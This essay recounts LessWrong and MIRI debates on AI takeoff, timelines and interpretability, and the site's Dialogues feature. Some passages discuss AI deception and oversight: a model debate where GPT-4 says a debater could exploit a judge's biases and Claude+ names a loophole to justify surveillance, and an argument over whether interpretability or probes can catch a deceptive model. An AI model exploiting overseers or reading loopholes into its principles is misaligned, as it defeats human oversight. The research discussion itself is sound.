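Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff. Christiano thought that GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and that companies would scale it up over the coming decades, with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would surprise people and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world.

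They had trouble finding evidence that would distinguish between these views. In October, Yudkowsky posted a result that he called "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later, he and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games. Yudkowsky thought it would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reports about it were true.

The clearest test they found was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at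 any of these contests. That would normally be problem six, but it would be problem three if problem six was geometry, or if problem six was algebra and problem three was combinatorics.

They were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given twice as much probability to what happened, and if none did, Christiano would have given slightly more:

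Gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

No gold: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, readers should give him twice as much weight as a forecaster. A commenter thought this was far too much, since neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano basically agreed and moved the advice to a footnote.

In the comments, a former juror at a similar contest gave a better reason for caution. Computers could probably already solve most Olympiad geometry problems, and in a year with enough mechanical questions, such as 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without any general ability. Christiano found this quite plausible. He was also uneasy that his view was unusual, since most people in deep learning probably agreed with Yudkowsky.

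In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced results at gold-medal level. One commenter wasn't sure that OpenAI's result met the terms of the bet. Christiano noted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the two bettors had sometimes given the deadline as "end of 2025" and sometimes as "before the 2025 IMO". The difference would have mattered if an AI had first reached the standard in the autumn. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. Both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was consistent with his forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

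Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, although by somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky won, and Christiano had clearly underestimated AI at mathematics, but the result is little help in judging which of them was right about takeoff. After the market resolved, a commenter wrote that they had lost track of the original disagreement.

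Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had first proposed betting on several other events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with over 10% real growth, caused by automation. If the world was about to end, Yudkowsky would win but could collect only shortly beforehand, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

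### The AMA of March 2022

MIRI closed the series with an AMA on LessWrong, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah had expressed interest in answering questions, mainly on Wednesday 2 March.

The longest exchange began when the user Vaniver asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the future, while the others often said things that were merely "not absurd". Christiano replied that he had a complete picture too, but it consisted of many possible futures, each with a probability. He thought neat stories that explain everything rarely work except in hindsight. Shah gave a similar answer.

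Soares warned that someone who imagines futures as lists of features can forget that some of the features are incompatible, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd. He recommended regularly describing at least one future in detail to check that it is possible. Vaniver added that half of all numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will estimate that a quarter of numbers are both, when none are. Similarly, a researcher might imagine a safe AI whose features could never occur together.

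Shah pointed out that the error can go the other way. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so multiplying gives an eighth for both, but the right answer is a quarter. Vaniver brought up plans for growing meat in factories, which seemed to need tanks that were both much bigger and much smaller. Shah replied with OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota. People had thought it would need many separate abilities, such as planning at several levels and coordinating with teammates, and that it was very unlikely to get them all at once. A standard training method, with some adjustments, produced them together.

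Shah was right that treating features as independent makes people too hopeful only if the features of a safe and useful AI tend to conflict. Yudkowsky thinks they do, but Ngo had already spent several evenings asking him why, so the argument about independence couldn't settle their disagreement.

Soares also asked the optimists for a detailed story in which things go well. Shah linked to one he had written a couple of years earlier. A commenter objected that in such a story, tools for reading the AI's thoughts might reveal that it planned to kill everyone, but not how to fix that. Shah agreed that his document didn't address this.

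Shah was more helpful on pivotal acts. He hoped that researchers would find a cheap way to align AI, that nearly everyone would use it, and that regulation would cover the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to call this a pivotal act that relied on a magical alignment method we wouldn't get in time. So the two disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, and the phrase "pivotal act" had partly hidden this. Another reader asked by what year there was a 10% chance of AGI, and how likely doom was if it came then. Shah answered "2030, 20%".

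Yudkowsky's answers were bleaker. A new doctoral student asked how to make a difference, and he said he had no advice because it wasn't clear to him what would help. Another reader returned to his remarks about theorem proving and asked whether part of alignment could be a theorem for a machine to prove. Yudkowsky said that if people could state such a theorem, they would be much closer to survival than they are.

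One reader asked what the conversations were for, since nearly everyone involved seemed to put the risk of catastrophe above 5%, which was already enough reason to act. Shah said he cared less about the number than about the model behind it, and that a new model could be worth more than the rest of his year's work if he believed it. He hadn't expected to get one, and the only gain he was confident of was that he could now describe Yudkowsky's views much better.

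Bensinger replied with a list of questions on which the field disagrees. *What is AI alignment about?* (2022), by a blogger sceptical of human-level AI, copies the list in full. One question is whether alignment is hard like writing a secure operating system that works first time, or like the engineering of the Manhattan Project. Others are whether to aim for one large disruptive act or a slow introduction of regulations, how secret research should be, whether AGI is just a larger GPT-3, whether smaller disasters will come first as warnings, and what governments should do. The list answers the reader well, because two people could both put the risk at 20% and still disagree on almost all of these questions.

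### What readers made of the logs

The series came to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count. A reader who admired its openness compared it to a decent-sized novel and asked whether anyone would produce a summary. Bensinger didn't plan to write one beyond his short notes, and preferred that readers write their own responses. Ben Pace, who was considering turning the series into a small book, thought parts of Christiano and Yudkowsky's long search for a bet weren't worth reading. Another reader, who found the series long and difficult, recommended a shorter exchange between the two men in the comments.

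The logs are long partly because they leave everything in. I think Pace was right about the bet, because the final post explains it better than the chat does. The exchanges with Ngo are harder to cut, because a short summary would probably keep Yudkowsky's conclusions but lose his repeated admissions that he couldn't explain the reasons for them. A LessWrong moderator who featured the first log wanted to make such conversations easier to hold on the site, which its Dialogues feature later did.

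In a later review, Oliver Habryka called that first log perhaps the best of the series. He thought it contained many of the important arguments for why alignment is hard, but found its argument "kind of closed off". If you accept it, much of what people call alignment research stops seeming useful, and it isn't clear what to do instead. Many people's jobs and funding also depend on the argument being wrong, so he doubted that the field could take it seriously.

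Habryka regretted spending about two years supporting a community that he thought was far too optimistic and mostly making things worse. He thought engaging more closely with the conversations would have prevented one of the biggest mistakes of his life. A commenter pointed out in his defence that the log hadn't existed two years earlier. Habryka replied that he had seen an early version before publication, but had still made many of his plans before it came out. He now wanted to read conversations about what to do next between people who already accepted the argument.

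Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been quite wrong, but not wrong enough for us to be safe. The commenter argued that GPT models showed a system could be fairly intelligent without pursuing goals. Ngo had made the same point in 2021 with weaker evidence. The commenter added that AIs would probably use concepts people could understand, and that careful control of training data might keep them from learning about human psychology or deception. But the commenter feared that economic pressure would make people hand over more control over time, because an agent that does the whole job is worth more than a tool that has to wait for a person. Companies have since turned language models into agents that work for hours on their own, so this fear has held up better than the commenter's reassurances.

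## The LessWrong Dialogues feature of 2023

The LessWrong team wanted to host conversations like MIRI's without copying them out of Discord. On 1 April 2023 it released a feature called Debates, which team member Ruby (2023) introduced in *[New LW Feature] "Debates"*. As with the MIRI logs, participants could talk in private, edit the text and publish it later. They could also debate live on the site while readers commented on individual replies.

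Ruby's announcement was also the first debate, between two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude+. Ruby asked Claude+ to defend AI safety via debate, the proposal in which two models argue before a human judge, and GPT-4 to criticise it. GPT-4's main objection was that debates reward winning, so a capable model might exploit the judge's biases instead of telling the truth. Claude+ defended the proposal twice, then called GPT-4's arguments very persuasive and agreed that debate needed other safeguards. Ruby had told Claude+ to be optimistic and found this concession suspicious.

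Ruby then had them argue about Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. When asked for a loophole in its own principles, Claude+ answered that it could read "respect human values" broadly enough to justify surveillance. GPT-4 replied that this kind of check only works if the model reports its loopholes honestly.

None of this shows how people would use the feature, since neither model started with a view of its own. But GPT-4's objection applies to people too, because anyone who has to argue one side in public has a reason to keep defending it after hearing a good reply. Later in 2023 the team opened a similar feature to everyone under a milder name, Dialogues.

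### Writing a Dialogue

To start a Dialogue, a user chose a title and invited one or more people, ideally after asking them. The draft then appeared among the invitees' drafts too. Everyone wrote in a shared editor modelled on Google Docs and could see what the others were typing. Participants could begin a reply before their partner had finished, as long as they let the partner post first. The team thought this kept the speed of a conversation in which people interrupt each other, while still letting everyone finish their thoughts.

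Partners could also see each other hesitate. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves*, a Dialogue between Habryka and Soares, a note records that Habryka started typing five or six times and kept deleting what he wrote.

Participants could edit their own text freely, for example to cut remarks about dinner, but their changes to a partner's text became suggestions that the partner could accept or reject. Habryka and Soares paused their conversation for a few days, decided to keep parts of it private, and left notes where they had removed text. Participants could also publish an unfinished Dialogue after three or four exchanges and add replies later, and readers could subscribe to it.

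The team advised people to open with their position or some questions, which is close to what Yudkowsky wished he and Ngo had done in 2021. It also hoped readers would get the detail they normally only overhear in person.

Some users wanted the conversation to branch, because a participant whose partner made four points had to answer all four at length or drop some, and a single thread made it hard to return to the dropped ones. Another user thought Dialogues received too few votes for the effort they took. A user who had written several replied that each had taken much less time than almost any of his posts. The critic looked at them, found that they had scored better than expected, and conceded the point, but suspected that their author found arguing unusually easy.

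### Finding a partner

At the launch, people advertised in the comments for partners to discuss decision theory, neuroscience or the causes of the industrial revolution. In November the team tried to automate the search. *New LessWrong feature* (2023), by the developer who led the work, describes the result. A page listed the users whose writing you had upvoted most in the past 18 months, with how often you agreed with them and what they usually commented on. You privately ticked anyone you would like to talk to. If they had ticked you as well, the site notified you both, gave you a short form about topics and format, and then created a Dialogue that summarised your answers.

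A retreat organiser had once told the developer that the most valuable part of an event is usually the hallway conversations between talks. A good host knows whom to introduce to whom, and the team wanted to see whether it could use voting data to make such introductions for thousands of people. It also wanted to publish thoughts too unfinished for an essay.

The use of voting data worried some people. The team had considered showing you recently active users who had ticked you, mixed in with others, so that seeing a name raised the odds that this person had ticked you by at most a factor of five. Odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%, could rise to 5 to 20, or 20%. A commenter replied with a list of papers in which researchers had identified people from supposedly anonymous data, including Netflix ratings. The commenter thought that judging each case separately would eventually lead to a mistake,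 and that the team should use only public data or ask permission.

The team answered that the most anyone could learn was who had ticked them, and that the team was too small to defend such minor secrets against skilled attackers. It also had to judge software libraries case by case, since any of them might have security holes. The commenter pointed out that a website needs libraries but doesn't need to expose private data. That was the better argument, though the harm in this case was probably small.

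Another user received a message saying that someone new was interested, opened the page, and found only one recently active person listed. The team replied that these messages went out only once a week, so they were hard to match to anyone's activity, and that the interested person might not be on the list. That addressed the timing, but the user could still make a fairly good guess about who it was.

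Others thought there was too much secrecy. One user's only worry about inviting people directly was that the notification might annoy them. The new system still sent a notification, but it didn't show who was interested or why. Another user proposed letting people choose to reveal their ticks. The team said this would be easy to build but wasn't sure how it would change the experience. Two users left the boxes empty because they had no topics to suggest, though they would have talked to almost anyone who did. They wanted a way to mark mild interest.

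One commenter asked why people had to choose a person before a topic, and suggested the reverse. The form offered topics only after a match, drawing them from a poll in which users had recorded their disagreements. When Habryka organised the best-known Dialogue, he started with a question and invited three people who he knew disagreed about it.

### Four years, thirteen or forty

In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Habryka, Cotra and colleagues spent three hours writing to each other about when AI could replace 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo, by then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40.

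Kokotajlo and Cotra both worked from a model that estimates how much computation it takes to train such an AI and when somebody will be able to afford it. Companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected them to reach training runs costing tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, then grow more slowly because the whole chip industry would have to expand. She gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers before the slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra said this difference was hard to argue about because one small piece of evidence could account for it.

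She expected more delays than Kokotajlo did, partly because useful products had come about two years later than she had imagined. He had also underestimated how long it takes to make things work, but he wanted to add a few years to his forecast to allow for this, whereas she and Erdil would multiply theirs. He said that people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, he said, nobody halves the slope of a graph of computing power to allow for unexpected problems. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he had doubled the time until then, which gave him 2027.

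Erdil gave a 50% chance that the model captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he expected the long wait typical of technologies that nobody has a plan for building.

The clearest crux was transfer, the ability to apply what was learned in one setting to a very different one. Cotra's example was that humans evolved to hunt antelope but can run companies with the same brains. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to get much better at this within a few years. Erdil thought that without it AI would keep failing in odd ways that stopped it from replacing people. Cotra thought developers could train AI directly for AI research, and compared the result to a grizzly bear, which has an instinct for catching salmon. She asked how Erdil would react if a model trained on other kinds of video game became decent at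 its first shooting game after an hour, and he said he would probably move substantially towards her view.

Kokotajlo then made up a scenario, and each of them gave their probability of AGI by 2027 as each stage came true.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
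| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger one plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat it as a co-worker, and it keeps learning from its work (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. It does nearly all of its developer's AI research (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

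Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% puzzled the others. It turned out he had taken stage 5 to mean an AI that could run the whole company. He said that if it could only do the research, he might hardly change his mind. In separate essays, they would probably have kept using the same words for different things.

The exercise also led to a bet of sorts. Kokotajlo reported in the comments on *AI Timelines* that he and Erdil had agreed over dinner on an event that would move one of them towards the other's view. The event was AI assistants building and running most of the machine-learning experiments designed by Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15.

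### How the forecasts have held up

The earliest of the three median forecasts is for late 2027, so none has failed yet. But AI has improved much faster than Erdil described. In his median future, an AI would win Olympiad gold in about five years; it took less than two. In the same future, a leading company might earn $30 billion a year after ten years. A commenter who reviewed the Dialogue in early 2025 noted that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and would earn about $30 billion in 2026 if the trend continued.

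In early 2025, Erdil cut his median estimate of the wait from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because, he said, AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks was improving at about the rate he had expected. Cotra shortened her estimate more, because AI's performance on tests with tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she had predicted. But she still found AI agents useless in her own work, and she had expected one to be booking her flights by then. Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 2027.

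He returned to the scenario in 2026 and thought the world had roughly reached stage 4, except that models did not yet truly keep learning. Another commenter put the world between stages 3 and 4 and calculated that the dates fitted well if each wait were 1.7 times as long. That put stage 4 at the end of 2026. The same arithmetic would put superintelligence around the middle of 2028, since the original date for it has passed. Kokotajlo said the scenario was never his median forecast, which would have been a year or two slower.

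Erdil had warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to say whether they had happened. By 2026 he couldn't remember how he had interpreted stage 4 when he gave it a 30% chance. He thought events matched the fastest 20–25% of the futures he had imagined, and said his predictions had been too pessimistic about progress because he was allowing for a possible bottleneck. Kokotajlo will probably win the dinner bet, since by late 2025 at least one of the commenters was letting AI write code without checking it.

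The format got mixed reviews. A moderator who featured the Dialogue welcomed Habryka's summary because Dialogues can be "a little tricky to wade through". Kokotajlo later ran the scenario exercise several more times. Participants told him that the discussion was less valuable than having to write down their own median future, so he mostly dropped that part.

### How much of a model do you have to explain?

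*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a debate about a research field. The field tries to match the small parts of a neural network to steps of an algorithm that people can understand, and then build up to the whole network. Neel Nanda worked in the field, Ryan Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that it was close to being useful, and Habryka moderated.

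Nanda's case began with the fact that models could have been a complete mess inside, and aren't. Researchers had found "induction heads", parts that notice when an earlier sequence is repeating and predict its next word, and neurons that respond to French text. The sceptics replied that a label like "French neuron" might describe when a part is active without describing what it does. They preferred to measure an explanation by writing it as simple code, putting the code in place of the part, and seeing how well the model still predicts text:

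share explained = (L_average − L_code) / (L_average − L_model)

*L* is the model's prediction error. *L_average* is the error when the part always gives its average output, *L_code* is the error when the code replaces the part, and *L_model* is the error of the untouched model. If the code works as well as the original part, the share is 100%. The sceptics thought simple induction would explain about 10–20% of what an induction head does. Nanda gave a better example, a part of the small model GPT-2 that stops it from copying earlier words. His students could explain 77% of that part's effect, or 30–40% with a more specific account.

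Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model should capture about 99% of its performance. Most of a model's advantage over crude guessing comes from things like basic grammar, which weak models also get right. By his rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only describe something as capable as GPT-3.5. If a model had learned to deceive people, the explanation could easily leave that out.

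Nanda called this compelling, but he thought GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right, not because it was 1% better at everything. If so, researchers could study those few things. He also suspected that some of the shortfall came from the test, because replacing one part disturbs the others. The sceptics asked why he blamed the test and not the explanation. As a fairer challenge, they proposed taking a task that only the large model can do and using the explanation to bring a small model 80% of the way there. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected Nanda to fail, and he wasn't very optimistic himself.

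The sceptics argued that even a complete explanation might not rule out deception, because harmless-looking parts could combine in unforeseen ways. Testing the methods would also be hard. A deceptive model built by simple means might be much easier to catch than a real one, while a model built by any means available might beat the tools unfairly. Habryka hoped that researchers would at least notice if neurons associated with murder and deception fired in response to an innocent question. The sceptics answered that a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, would detect this with less effort.

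The participants didn't reach agreement, and Greenblatt was somewhat sad that they hadn't even found a crux. But they had sketched several projects, including one to find out why Llama 2, an open model, refuses some requests. A week later, Andy Arditi posted the first experiments on that model's refusals.

One of the best arguments came from the comments and concerned sparse autoencoders, which many researchers were hoping to use. These rewrite a model's activity as a few active "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals using fifty variables, such as size and furriness. An autoencoder might find a "giraffe" feature that comes from the data, even though the part of the model that draws has no concept of a giraffe. Sam Marks described a partial test in which he and his collaborators scrambled a model's weights and trained an autoencoder on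 the result. The features looked much worse than those from the real model. So the features can't come from the data alone, but the model may not use them in its calculations.

Nanda has since moved towards the sceptics. In May 2025 he published an essay called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Two months later, in an interview with Wiblin, he described going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer hoped to reverse-engineer whole models and saw the field as one useful tool among many. According to 80,000 Hours, he still runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

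### Later use

The EA Forum introduced its own Dialogues on 21 November 2023, together with a week of debate about donations, and someone from the prediction-market company Manifold joked about stealing the idea. On LessWrong, Habryka and Greenblatt discussed AI companies' safety commitments in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*. Habryka, who runs the site, took part in that Dialogue and in the three others described here, so people may have needed an organiser, which ticking boxes didn't provide, more than they needed an editor.

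At the launch, the button for starting a Dialogue was in the site's main menu. By March 2024, a user was telling others to look for it on somebody's profile, and a later reply directed them to a separate page instead. The feature had evidently survived but become less prominent. In 2026, Toby Ord cited *AI Timelines* in an essay on forecasting, and its participants were still arguing in the comments about which stage the world had reached. This shows lasting interest in an old Dialogue but is little evidence of how many people were still writing new ones.
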